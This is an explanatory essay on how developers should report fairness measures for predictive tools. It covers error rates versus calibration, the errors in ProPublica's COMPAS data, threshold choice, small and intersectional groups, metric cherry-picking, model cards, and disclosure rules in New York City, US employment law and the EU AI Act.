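*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) argues that researchers exaggerate how much fairness constraints reduce accuracy because they measure accuracy against rearrest. This is a reason to doubt precise estimates of the reduction, though the distortion is probably smallest for violent arrests. But the paper also says that no reliable data exist on who commits crimes, so it is equally hard to show that the constraints don't reduce accuracy at all.

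### Medical cost and medical need

Hospitals have better records of the outcomes they care about. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial tool that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care. The tool was meant to find people with complex health needs, but its developer had trained it to predict the cost of patients' care. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for enrolment in its care programme, and referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who considered whether the patients would benefit.

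The score was roughly calibrated for cost but not for illness. Among the 5 percent of patients with the highest scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of conditions, probably in part because they faced more barriers to getting care. An accurate prediction of cost therefore understated Black patients' need, even though the tool did not use race.

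Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the cutoff were equally ill. Black patients' share of those above the cutoff rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) attributes this increase to replacing cost with a closer measure of need, but the simulation did not train a new model. When Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models, that share was 14.1 percent with a model that predicted cost and 26.7 percent with one that predicted chronic conditions.

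The tool's developer confirmed the problem in data on 3.7 million patients. Working with the researchers, it tried a label that combined health and cost. With that label, the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients compared with white patients with the same scores fell by 84 percent.

A developer may not need much data to find such a problem. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that, in the same case, a method named AEquity could identify the least biased of three labels using data from 1,024 patients. But this only works if someone has recorded a better label, and there is no record of undetected crimes.

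### Moving the threshold

Even with a perfect label, error rates depend on the threshold, which the deployer often chooses. Suppose a model gives calibrated scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 to two groups of 1,000 people each. In group A, 300 people score 0.2, 400 score 0.5 and 300 score 0.8. In group B, the numbers are 600, 300 and 100. The table shows the results at two thresholds.

| | Group A, threshold 0.5 | Group B, threshold 0.5 | Group A, threshold 0.8 | Group B, threshold 0.8 |
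|---|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 52% | 26% | 12% | 3% |
| False-negative rate | 12% | 34% | 52% | 77% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 58% | 80% | 80% |

Moving the threshold does not change any scores, so the model is calibrated in both cases. The higher threshold cuts the gap in false-positive rates from 26 to 9 percentage points, but the ratio between the rates rises from 2 to nearly 4. The tool meets predictive parity only at the higher threshold. A developer free to choose the threshold and whether to report the gap as a difference or a ratio could make the same model look better or worse. A threshold low enough to flag everyone gives both groups a false-positive rate of 100 percent, which removes the gap.

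In Broward County, a threshold of 5 flagged 46 percent of defendants, and a threshold of 8 would have flagged 19 percent. A developer whose customers use different thresholds therefore cannot give one false-positive rate for all of them. It can publish how many people at each score did and did not have the outcome, for each group. Readers can then calculate the error rates at any threshold.

### The mistake in ProPublica's data

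An error in ProPublica's dataset shows that the choice of test data affects the two families differently. The dataset's criminal records ended around 1 April 2016, so nobody assessed after 1 April 2014 could be followed for a full two years. In *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, the economist Matias Barenstein found that ProPublica had kept 998 people assessed after that date who reoffended, but dropped those who did not. Removing those 998 leaves 6,216 people and lowers the overall base rate from 45.1 to 36.2 percent.

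| | Black defendants, published | Black defendants, corrected | White defendants, published | White defendants, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| False-positive rate | 44.8% | 44.8% | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |
| Reoffended despite no flag | 35% | 27% | 29% | 22% |

The false-positive rates stay the same because they depend only on people who did not reoffend, and the correction removes none of them. The false-negative rates barely change because COMPAS had flagged about the same share of the 998 reoffenders it removes as of the other reoffenders. Correcting ProPublica's mistake therefore does not change its main finding.

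Northpointe's preferred measure changes much more. On the corrected figures, a flag on a white defendant was wrong slightly more often than it was right. Northpointe used the same data in its reply without noticing the error, which had made its tool's flags look more reliable than they were. The difference in base rates is about as large as before, so the correction does not remove the conflict between the measures.

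Developers can cause the same distortion without making a mistake. Suppose a medical test has a false-positive rate of 10 percent and a false-negative rate of 20 percent. If half the people in the test data are sick, its positive predictive value is 89 percent. In a clinic where 5 percent of patients are sick, the same error rates result in a positive predictive value of 30 percent. Error rates often change less than predictive values between populations, but they can change too if the new population's cases are harder or easier to tell apart.

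### What 50 people can show

A test set is a sample, so its error rates are estimates. Suppose it includes 50 people from one group who did not have the outcome, and the tool flagged 15 of them. The estimated false-positive rate is 30 percent, and its standard error is

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 50) = 0.065.

The usual 95 percent confidence interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, runs from 17 to 43 percent. Wilson's method, which is more reliable for small samples, gives 19 to 44 percent. Both intervals are wide enough to include ProPublica's false-positive rate for white defendants and nearly reach its rate for Black defendants.

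All 50 people in this calculation lacked the outcome. If the test set had only 50 people from the group and half of them had the outcome, the estimate would be based on 25 people and the simple interval would run from 12 to 48 percent. A margin of three points would require about 900 people without the outcome. ProPublica's data included 1,795 Black defendants and 1,488 white defendants without the outcome, which gives margins of just over two points, so chance does not explain the 21-point gap between the two groups.

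Small samples also make equal error rates look different. If a tool's true false-positive rate is 30 percent in two groups, the rates measured in samples of 50 from each will differ by about seven percentage points on average. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) warns that fairness metrics exaggerate disparities when they ignore this uncertainty.

### Groups within groups

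Sample size becomes a bigger problem with intersectional groups such as Black women over 45, which combine two or more attributes. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) recommends reporting results for these groups as well as for each attribute separately. It cites the Gender Shades study, which found that three commercial gender classifiers made more errors on women with darker skin than on women overall or people with darker skin overall.

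Results for single attributes can hide such a problem completely. Suppose each of four groups has 100 people without the outcome, and the false-positive rate is 30 percent for Black women and white men but 10 percent for Black men and white women. The rate is then 20 percent for men, women, Black people and white people, so separate evaluations by race and by sex would both show equal false-positive rates.

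Groups shrink quickly when a developer checks every combination of attributes. The COMPAS data have six racial categories, three age bands and two sexes, which makes 36 groups. If a developer set aside a third of ProPublica's 7,214 defendants for testing, each group would have 67 people on average, and many would have far fewer.

In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of deciding whether a gap between groups matters. The common approach treats any gap above ten points as a problem, while their own method tests each gap against the uncertainty for a group of that size. They trained models on the COMPAS data and on census data about income, then measured how often each group received a favourable prediction. The ten-point rule flagged gaps for small COMPAS groups that chance could explain. In the census data, it missed a smaller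 gap for a group large enough to rule out chance.

A significance test cannot detect a difference if the group is too small. If a tool gives half of all people an unfavourable prediction, at least 9 people in a group of 10 must receive one before the group's rate is significantly higher. If the tool gives 90 percent of people an unfavourable prediction, even a group whose members all receive one must have at least 35 members for the difference to be significant. Testing error rates requires larger groups, because each rate is calculated from only some of a group's members.

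A developer should not describe a group as fairly treated just because a test found no significant gap, since the group may have been too small for the test to detect one. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) has the same weakness. It counts only the part of a gap that exceeds its statistical uncertainty, so a small group can add nothing to the total even if the tool treats it badly. Running many tests can have the opposite effect and show gaps where none exist. Testing 36 groups at a 5 percent significance level would produce about two false alarms on average, even if the tool were perfectly fair.

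*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) describes a method that gives usable estimates, with confidence intervals, for groups of fewer than 25 people. Methods that borrow information from related groups assume those groups are somewhat similar, which is risky when one combination of attributes may be unlike the rest. Collecting more data on the group avoids that assumption.

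### What to publish beside a fairness figure

For a reader to interpret a fairness figure, the developer needs to publish the following with it:

- The recorded outcome, what it stands in for, and any reason to think the records are less complete for one group. Ragnedda and Ruiu would also require auditors to explain why the proxy represents the intended goal.
- The threshold, who chose it, and results at other thresholds that deployers are likely to use.
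- The source and dates of the test data, whom the developer excluded, and each group's base rate both there and, if known, where the tool will be used.
- How the developer defined the groups and assigned people to them, and which groups it left out. *meval* (2025), a toolbox for testing models, lets users set a minimum group size, so readers need to know what that minimum was.
- The four counts in each group's confusion matrix, with a confidence interval for every rate.
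- Every measure and group the developer tested. Ferrara and colleagues ask for all tested metrics because an auditor could otherwise report only the most favourable one.

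## Whether a report must choose between the measures

It is tempting to conclude from the impossibility theorems that a developer has to pick one family of measures and report that one. The argument goes like this:

1. When base rates differ, no imperfect model can satisfy both families.
2. The developer must therefore choose which family to equalise across groups.
3. The report should present the measures the developer chose.

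The first premise is true, apart from narrow exceptions such as a tool that never wrongly flags anyone, but the other two premises do not follow from it.

### Equalising a measure and disclosing it

Under the theorems, a developer cannot equalise both families of measures but can still equalise neither. Small gaps on every measure may be better than a perfect match on one and a large gap on another. The hypothetical Broward County tool with false-positive rates of 38 and 32 percent equalised none of the measures, but none of its gaps exceeded six percentage points. A clinic might reasonably ignore parity while building a model and try to miss as few sick patients as possible.

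A developer who equalises none of the fairness measures still decides that the gaps in the finished model are acceptable, even if only by releasing it. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) discusses a similar choice in software that detects skin cancer. Precision (another name for positive predictive value) falls when the software flags harmless moles, and recall (1 minus the false-negative rate) falls when it misses melanomas. A developer can combine the two into one score, which requires deciding how much each counts. If the developer reports the two separately, someone still has to weigh them when deciding how high each must be before the software is good enough to use.

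The second premise is therefore true only in the weaker sense that the developer has to accept some combination of gaps. The third premise would be false even if the second were entirely true. A developer can report a model's values on every measure, even though they can't all be equal across groups. ProPublica's tables contained both its own measure and Northpointe's. A developer that aimed for equal error rates has good reason to say so in the report, but that aim doesn't justify leaving out the positive predictive values.

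### What the original model card asks for

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), which introduced model cards, recommends that a card for a yes-or-no classifier list four error rates: the false-positive rate, the false-negative rate, the false discovery rate and the false omission rate. The false discovery rate is the share of flagged people without the outcome (1 minus the positive predictive value), and the false omission rate is the share of unflagged people who have it. The four rates cover both families of measures, so the paper does not ask developers to choose which to disclose.

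The card should also explain which of these rates the developer prioritised and why. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of a surveillance system, where the operators may want a low false-negative rate while the people under surveillance want a low false-positive rate. The developer should state and justify the decision threshold, and a digital card should ideally have a slider that shows results at other thresholds. Mitchell and colleagues also ask for results by group and by combinations of groups, with confidence intervals where possible.

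The first sample card in "Model Cards for Model Reporting" describes a model that detects smiles in photographs of celebrities. It gives one pair of false-positive and false-negative rates and another of false discovery and false omission rates, all broken down by age and gender with 95 percent confidence intervals. According to the card, all four rates fall between 0.04 and 0.14 at the threshold of 0.5. The false discovery rate is much higher for older men than for other groups, so when the model labels an older man as smiling, it is more likely to be wrong. Men as a whole have a higher false-negative rate, so the model misses more of their smiles. A card with only one pair of rates would have left out one of these findings.

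The sample card's reasons are less complete. It explains that the false-positive and false-negative rates measure unequal errors between groups, but not which kind of error the developers tried hardest to avoid. The second sample card, for a model that scores how toxic a comment is, uses neither family. It reports how well the scores separate toxic from harmless comments for each identity term, such as "lesbian" or "gay". That measure needs no threshold, but a website cannot use it to determine how many harmless comments about gay people the model would flag at the site's threshold.

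### Three reports on one model

The earlier example with two groups of 1,000 people shows how much depends on what the developer prints. The base rates are 50 and 30 percent, and the model flags everyone with a score of 0.7. The developer could describe it accurately in any of these ways:

- **Report 1.** When the model flags someone, it is right 70 percent of the time in both groups.
- **Report 2.** The false-positive rate is 36 percent in group A and 8.6 percent in group B. The false-negative rate is 16 percent in group A and 53.3 percent in group B.
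- **Report 3.** The counts for each group are as follows.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, had the outcome | 420 | 140 |
| Flagged, did not | 180 | 60 |
| Not flagged, had the outcome | 80 | 160 |
| Not flagged, did not | 320 | 640 |

Report 1 leaves out the large gaps in error rates, and most people would take it as evidence that the model treats the groups alike. Readers could not calculate those gaps from the 70 percent figure. The report also doesn't give the number of people flagged, which could be ten in each group or several hundred. Even with the base rates, a reader could therefore calculate only that the false-positive rate is at most 43 percent in group A and 18 percent in group B.

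Report 2 shows those gaps but can mislead in the other direction, because a reader cannot tell how reliable a flag is without the base rates. Someone who assumed that half of each group had the outcome would calculate positive predictive values of 70 percent for group A and 84 percent for group B, and wrongly conclude that a flag is less reliable in group A. If the base rate were 10 percent in both groups, the same error rates would give values of 21 and 38 percent.

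Report 3 contains everything in the other two, plus the base rates. This model has only two scores, so the counts also show that it is calibrated. In both groups, 70 percent of flagged people and 20 percent of unflagged people have the outcome. To show calibration for a model with ten scores, the developer would have to give the counts at each score.

The counts don't show why the model behaves this way. The developer could have randomised some flags to equalise the error rates, but this would have made flags in group B less reliable. Report 3 omits both this option and the reason for rejecting it. It also doesn't show whether the developer ignored useful information about one group, as the dishonest official did in the detention example. A reader needs a written explanation to learn these things.

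A developer who prefers percentages can give three for each group: the base rate, the positive predictive value and the false-negative rate. Chouldechova's equation then supplies the false-positive rate. For group B it is

0.3/0.7 × 0.3/0.7 × (1 − 0.533) = 0.086.

So the equation that shows why the two families of measures conflict also makes it easy to report both. Once a developer has published those three figures, readers can calculate the false-positive rate, even if the developer didn't want to draw attention to it. Counts are still better than percentages alone, because they also show how many people were in the test.

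### Claims and pass marks the theorems rule out

The theorems limit what a developer can truthfully claim. Suppose a company says its hiring model is imperfect but "fair on all standard measures", and the base rates in its test data are 50 and 30 percent. If the positive predictive value is 70 percent in both groups and the false-negative rate is 20 percent in both, the false-positive rates must be 34.3 and 14.7 percent. A reader can therefore reject the claim of exact equality without seeing the model. If the company means that every gap is small, it has to report how large the gaps are.

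The same goes for a rule that a model must satisfy before a company releases it or a customer buys it. If the rule requires exact equality on both families of measures, it will reject almost every model when base rates differ, including the best one available. A rule with some tolerance may work, but only for sufficiently accurate models. Suppose the base rates are those above, and the rule allows the groups to differ by at most five points on the false-positive rate, the false-negative rate and the positive predictive value. If each error rate averages 20 percent across the two groups, the positive predictive values can get no closer than 77.5 and 66.9 percent while the error rates stay within the limit, so the model fails. If each error rate averages 10 percent, the model can pass. For example, if both error rates are 12.5 percent in group A and 7.5 percent in group B, the positive predictive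 values are 87.5 and 84.1 percent.

Whoever writes such a rule therefore sets a minimum accuracy, perhaps without realising it. That may be a good idea when the alternative is to use no model, but it is a bad idea if the rejected model would have replaced human decisions that had larger gaps and more errors.

The theorems also show why it is misleading not to disclose a deliberate adjustment. A developer who has equalised the false-positive rates by changing some people's flags has usually made another measure worse, and often reduced accuracy too, so reporting only the improvement would hide these effects. The theorems do not themselves create a duty to disclose, but they give readers good reason to ask what got worse.

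### Choosing the measure after seeing the results

The case for publishing both families looks easy to make so far, but there is also a case for naming one primary measure, because a developer with a dozen results might draw attention to the most flattering. *Fairness Hacking* (Meding and Hagendorff, 2023) compares this to p-hacking, in which a researcher tries many analyses until one produces a statistically significant result. A developer can do it by switching measures or by switching the groups it compares.

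The paper demonstrates the first method with a model that predicts how much patients use medical care, trained on an American health survey. The model was right 86.4 percent of the time. Of twelve measures, four indicated bias against white people and eight indicated bias against Black people. When widowed people were compared with everyone else, two measures pointed one way and ten the other. An engineer who wanted a particular conclusion could therefore find a measure to support it. The larger count doesn't settle which group the model is biased against, because the measures overlap and one on the paper's list, the difference in base rates, describes the patients rather than the model.

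The second method is subtler, because a developer can use the usual protection against p-hacking to hide a gap. The model's true-positive rates differed by 12.1 points between racial groups, with a confidence interval from 0.3 to 23.8. Meding and Hagendorff then corrected for the 134 attributes in the survey that they could have tested. The corrected interval included zero, so the gap was no longer statistically significant. This correction is appropriate for someone who searches all 134 attributes for a gap, but a company could also test many irrelevant attributes to make a racial gap look like chance.

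They mainly recommend deciding in advance which measure suits the use, and justifying that choice. They doubt that developers should report every measure, because the results can contradict each other and make fairness seem relative. But they concede that a full list can help uncover hidden moral assumptions, and say that developers who publish one should explain why they discounted some of the results.

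*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) offers a form for making such decisions in advance. Before training, the developer writes down the outcome, the data, the measures of success and any threshold. Before the final test, the developer records the finished model, any further analyses and any changes to the original plan. Changes are allowed, but readers can see them. The form is for predictive research in general, but it could easily include a fairness measure.

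Hofman and colleagues tried it with six doctoral students who were predicting teenage depression from survey answers. All but one saw clear value in it. Several needed reminders to commit to a plan before training. When asked what they would do after a disappointing test result, three described steps that would have reused the test data. With six people and no comparison group, the trial mainly shows that having a form does not ensure that people follow it.

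Committing to a measure is also not enough if the developer can still change how to calculate it. In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023) trained 61,440 models to predict who had public health insurance in the United States. Their fairness measure was the larger of the gaps in true-positive and false-positive rates between racial groups, on a scale from 0 to 1. They calculated it for each model in 28 ways. Some combined all minority groups into one, some left out small groups, and some used only people from one place, such as Los Angeles. For 94.5 percent of the models, the highest and lowest results differed by at least 0.9.

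Very small groups probably account for much of that variation. The smallest racial category made up about 0.01 percent of the data, and a group with only one or two people in the test can easily have an error rate of 0 or 100 percent. Most developers comparing two large groups would not be able to vary their results that much. Still, the study shows that a developer who commits to a measure should commit to the groups and the test data at the same time.

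Even a complete plan has a weakness specific to this subject, because the theorems and the base rates make the results partly predictable. A developer who trains a model for accuracy can expect the scores to be roughly calibrated and, if the base rates differ, the error rates to be unequal. The developer can therefore name calibration as the primary measure before the test and be fairly confident of a good result. Northpointe could have registered predictive parity in good faith years before ProPublica's investigation, and most readers would still have wanted to see the false-positive rates.

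A developer can choose a primary measure and still disclose the others, because the two practices solve different problems. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026) recommends combining them when checking whether an update has changed a model's fairness. The auditor sets and justifies the largest acceptable difference before looking at the results, and allows for an inconclusive outcome. The report still gives each group's true-positive and false-positive rates before and after the update. If the developer also gave each group's base rates, readers could calculate the predictive values.

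### Whether people can use a long report

A full table is of little use if nobody understands it. Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, tested how well 35 human-resources employees and 35 job seekers understood fairness measures. The participants used a dashboard that displayed four measures for an invented job-recommendation system and combined them into an overall score, with weights the participants could change.

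Of the 70 participants, 42 correctly named the group that the system treated worst on an attribute they chose. They understood the measures less well, with a median test score of 39.6 percent before they used the dashboard and 43.2 percent afterwards. People who felt they understood the dashboard scored only slightly better than those who didn't, and feeling that they understood it was associated mainly with having seen such measures before. The human-resources employees did no better than the job seekers. Twenty-two participants said they felt overwhelmed in some way.

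One of the four measures was the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. Verheyden and colleagues explain that a value below 0.8 usually counts as a sign of discrimination, so a higher ratio is better. They later warn that some people might take a high ratio to mean the system is fair "when it actually indicates the opposite", but by their own definition those people would be right. If specialists writing about how people misunderstand measures can get the direction of one wrong, a developer should not expect customers to interpret a table of measures without an explanation.

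The experiment supports putting an explanation beside each number, and perhaps checking whether people have understood it. It does not show that people would do better with a single figure, because no group of participants received one. The dashboard already highlighted the worst results and offered explanations, and participants had about 17 minutes for the tasks, with nothing at stake. The four measures did not include error rates or calibration.

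For most developers, a short summary followed by the counts would be a sensible compromise. The summary could give the primary measure, the reason for choosing it, and the largest gap on any other measure, so that readers can learn the main drawback without reading a table. For the two-group example, it might read: "We aimed for flags that are equally reliable in both groups, and 70 percent of flags are correct in each. As a result, the model misses 53 percent of people with the outcome in group B, compared with 16 percent in group A."

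Developers more often report too little about fairness than too much. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and found that about 60 percent addressed bias and fairness at all, often superficially. When a developer leaves out an awkward figure, readers can seldom find it in another report. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) collected about 102,000 published test results for AI models, mostly on matters other than group fairness. For 98.2 percent of the combinations of model and test, only one party had reported a result.

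Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged this limit from the start, writing that a card's value depends on the integrity of its creators and that standardisation was unlikely to prevent misleading cards in the near term. They suggested outside audits as one addition. An auditor with the test data can recalculate the figures, and can use a published plan to check whether the developer later changed the measure.

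### Why no list of measures is complete

Even if publishing two families is better than publishing one, no finite list of measures can prove a model fair, at least on a strict definition of fairness. *The Pokémon Theorem* (May 2026) considers criteria that compare an average between two groups, such as the average score or the share of people flagged. It proves that if the two groups' data differ at all, a model can pass every criterion on any finite list and still fail another one.

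Suppose half of group A score 0.3 and half 0.7, while half of group B score 0.1 and half 0.9. In both groups, the average score is 0.5 and half the people score above 0.5, so the groups would pass a checklist that compares only those two figures. But if a bank offers its best terms only to people who score above 0.8, half of group B qualify and nobody in group A does. Adding a criterion for scores above 0.8 would reveal this difference, but two other groups could pass all three criteria and still differ elsewhere in their scores.

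The proof represents the overall difference between the groups' data as a vector in an infinite-dimensional space. Each criterion is also a vector, and it detects only the part of the difference that lies along its own direction. If the model passes a criterion, the difference is at right angles to it. A finite list of criteria can't cover every direction in this space, so a difference can be at right angles to all of them. Another criterion that points along that difference will always detect it.

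Unlike the theorems of Chouldechova and of Kleinberg and colleagues, this theorem applies even when base rates are equal and the model passes everything on the list. It shows that passing is not enough to establish fairness.

How much this matters in practice depends on whether the remaining differences are important. The theorem counts any difference between the groups' data as potential unfairness, but many differences are harmless, and Hedden's example of coins and rooms shows that even a difference in risk need not be unfair. The theorem also describes the worst case, and on the COMPAS data the difference left by the best two criteria was too small to measure. However, those criteria were mathematical combinations chosen for the purpose, not familiar measures such as the false-positive rate.

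The theorem also does not prevent a developer from reporting every measure that can be calculated from a confusion matrix. These measures all depend on four counts, so a developer who publishes those counts for each group has disclosed every such measure at that threshold, including any invented later. This falls far short of proving the model fair, but it means the report does not have to choose between the two families of measures.

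*The Pokémon Theorem* ends by arguing that designers should choose their criteria deliberately for the people a model affects. It suggests that courts may have most reason to want equal error rates, while employers may have more reason to select each group at the same rate. This advice is about which gaps to reduce. The lesson for reporting is that a developer should not write "the model passed all our fairness tests" without saying what the tests were and why they matter for the model's use.

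### Who justifies the threshold

Mitchell and colleagues ask the developer to explain the threshold, but the developer often doesn't set it. *Decision-centric fairness* (2025) points out that an organisation may know its limits only when it starts using the model. A fraud office, for example, can flag only as many cases as it has staff to investigate. *Operationalizing Fairness* (2026) describes how one model can serve several threshold policies, each with different ethical priorities.

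The earlier model gives people in two groups scores of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. An office with enough staff for 1,100 investigations can use a threshold of 0.5, at which innocent people in group A are twice as likely to be flagged as those in group B. An office that can manage only 400 has to use 0.8, which raises the ratio to nearly four. The developer cannot justify either ratio in advance, because it depends on a staffing budget the developer has not seen.

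A dispute over Amazon's facial recognition service, Rekognition, shows how neither of the two parties can end up taking responsibility. In 2018 the ACLU, an American civil-liberties organisation, used the service to compare photographs of members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs. It left the similarity threshold at the default of 80 percent. The service wrongly matched 28 of the 535 members, and a disproportionate number of those 28 were people of colour.

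Wood (2018), in *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition*, replied for Amazon that the default threshold suited a broad range of uses but that police should set it much higher. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, lets customers choose the threshold. It recommends 99 percent for law enforcement and accepts 80 percent for sorting personal photographs, where a few wrong matches do little harm. The ACLU answered that Amazon's website showed an 80 percent setting for verifying a user's identity from a face, and that Amazon had in effect admitted the product was "dangerous out of the box".

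Amazon was right that no single threshold suits both a police search and a photo album. But Amazon still chose a default of 80 percent, and customers who never open the settings will use it for whatever they are doing. A developer who supplies a default, or recommends a setting in its advertising, should therefore explain which uses the setting is for and what errors to expect in those uses. If the setting would be dangerous in an obvious use, the developer could require customers to choose their own.

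AWS now publishes a document similar to a model card for the face-matching service, in which it recommends that customers test the service on their own content for each use. That is good advice, but a police department may have neither the labelled photographs nor the expertise to follow it. The developer usually has more of both, and can publish results for each group at every threshold that customers are likely to use.

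*3.4.2.3 Evaluation*, part of the documentation guidance from Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies and other organisations, suggests giving examples of which measures apply to which uses. It also says that stating a model's limits clearly might give the developer some protection from liability if others misuse it. That possible protection gives companies a reason to be open, but it could also encourage them to list many warnings and leave the customer with the blame.

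The fairest division is for each party to justify the decisions it controls. The developer answers for the outcome label, the training aim, any adjustments between groups and the default threshold. The deployer answers for the threshold it uses and for what happens to the people it flags, since it knows how much harm a wrong flag does and how many cases it can handle. It also needs to check the error rates on its own population, because the base rates there may differ from those in the developer's test. A fraud office may investigate only 400 people because it lacks staff, but it still has to justify what it does to the innocent people among them.

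## What laws and reporting standards ask developers to disclose

Most laws on automated decisions do not specify whether developers should report calibration or error rates. New York City requires a figure that measures neither. The European Union will require accuracy figures for groups but lets the developer choose the metric, and Colorado will require a description of a tool's known limitations but no figures. American discrimination law does not specify either measure, but it restricts what a developer may do to make a measure equal across groups.

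### Impact ratios in New York City

Local Law 144 covers software that employers in New York City use to screen people for jobs and promotions. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer may use such a tool only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year and information about the audit is public. The city began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023. These duties apply to employers, so the law affects developers mostly through customers who need an audit to publish.

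AGORA's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools*, an entry in a collection of AI laws, reproduces the requirement that the audit "calculate the selection rate for each category" and "calculate the impact ratio for each category". The selection rate is the share of a group that the tool moves forward. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023), the impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group.

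Neither calculation uses the outcome, so the ratio doesn't belong to either family of measures. It expresses statistical parity as a fraction. Suppose the earlier two-group model is a hiring tool, where the outcome is doing the job well and a flag means an interview. The model selects 600 of 1,000 people in group A and 200 of 1,000 in group B, so group B's impact ratio is 0.33. The table compares this with three other ways of selecting from the same applicants.

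| | Selected in group A | Selected in group B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, flags 70% reliable in both groups | 60% | 20% | 0.33 |
| Same model, adjusted for equal error rates | 39.7% | 33.3% | 0.84 |
| Perfect prediction | 50% | 30% | 0.60 |
| Lottery | 40% | 40% | 1.00 |

By the usual benchmark of 0.8, a tool that never made a mistake would look suspect here, and a lottery would look ideal.

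The ratio has a practical advantage in hiring because it needs no record of job performance. Employers rarely find out how the people they rejected would have performed, so they usually cannot calculate a false-negative rate. A manager's biased reviews also cannot distort the ratio.

The rule is weaker for tools that produce scores, because the auditor compares the share of each group scoring above the median of the whole sample, even if the employer uses a different cutoff. In the earlier model, which gives scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the median across both groups is 0.5, and 30 percent of group A and 10 percent of group B score above it. The published ratio would therefore be 0.33. But an employer who interviews everyone with a score of at least 0.5 selects 70 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B, so the ratio for its actual decisions is 0.57.

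The employer does not have to do anything about a poor ratio. RiskTemplate's compliance guide *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) notes that the city has confirmed this and that auditors may leave out categories with less than 2 percent of the data.

Compliance seems to be low, though nobody knows how low. For *Null Compliance* (2024), student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 of them. Employers decide for themselves whether their software falls under the law, so an outsider cannot tell whether an employer with no report is breaking the law or has no covered tool.

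The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law in December 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 potential violations among the same companies. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. In November 2026, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) told clients to expect tougher enforcement from the city department responsible for the law, which has more money and staff under a new commissioner. The warning covers all of the department's work, so it is only weak evidence about the hiring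 law.

### Disparate impact and separate thresholds

The benchmark of 0.8 comes from federal employment law. A hiring practice has a disparate impact if it excludes one group much more often than another, even if the employer applies it to everyone and intends no harm. Federal guidelines from 1978 generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of disparate impact. This is a rule of thumb, and courts also consider whether chance could explain the gap.

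An employer whose practice fails this test can still defend it under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act by showing that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the worker can win by identifying an alternative with less disparate impact that the employer refused to adopt.

The employer's defence does take outcomes into account, because employers usually show that a test is job related by comparing scores with job performance. The 1978 guidelines also describe a test as potentially unfair if one group scores lower without a corresponding difference in performance. This closely resembles base rate tracking, the weak form of calibration that Stewart and colleagues proved incompatible with equal error rates. The two-group model passes because its average scores of 0.5 and 0.3 match the base rates. An employer with an impact ratio of 0.33 might therefore have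 a respectable defence. The legal process has no set step for considering error rates, though a worker could offer them as evidence.

In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. The order did not repeal the statute, and workers can still sue.

American law is much stricter about one remedy, using different scoring rules for different groups. Since 1991, Title VII has barred employers from adjusting employment test scores, or using "different cutoff scores", on the basis of race or sex. The adjusted model in the table drops some high scorers from group A and adds some low scorers from group B. If the groups were races, using it as a hiring test would almost certainly be illegal, despite its much better impact ratio. Corbett-Davies and colleagues' rule for equal false-positive rates in Broward County would also face a serious constitutional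 challenge, because courts apply their most demanding review when a government treats people differently by race.

Adjusting for sex is easier to justify. In the Loomis case, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed COMPAS to take a defendant's sex into account because this made the scores more accurate. So, at least for sex, adjusting for a group to improve calibration can be easier to defend in American courts than adjusting to equalise errors.

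None of this stops a developer from measuring every gap and publishing it. A developer barred from using separate thresholds can still look for better features, or choose the model with the smallest gaps from several that are equally accurate. The law deters publication indirectly. As RiskTemplate points out, plaintiffs can use a published disparity against a company, and a cautious company may prefer not to run the test.

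### Accuracy for specific groups in the European Union

The EU AI Act has the most detailed rules on reporting a system's performance by group. They apply to high-risk systems, which include many tools for hiring, credit scoring and predicting reoffending. Article 15 requires the provider, the Act's term for the developer, to declare "the levels of accuracy and the relevant accuracy metrics" in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, those instructions must also give, "when appropriate", the system's performance for the specific people or groups on whom it is meant to be used.

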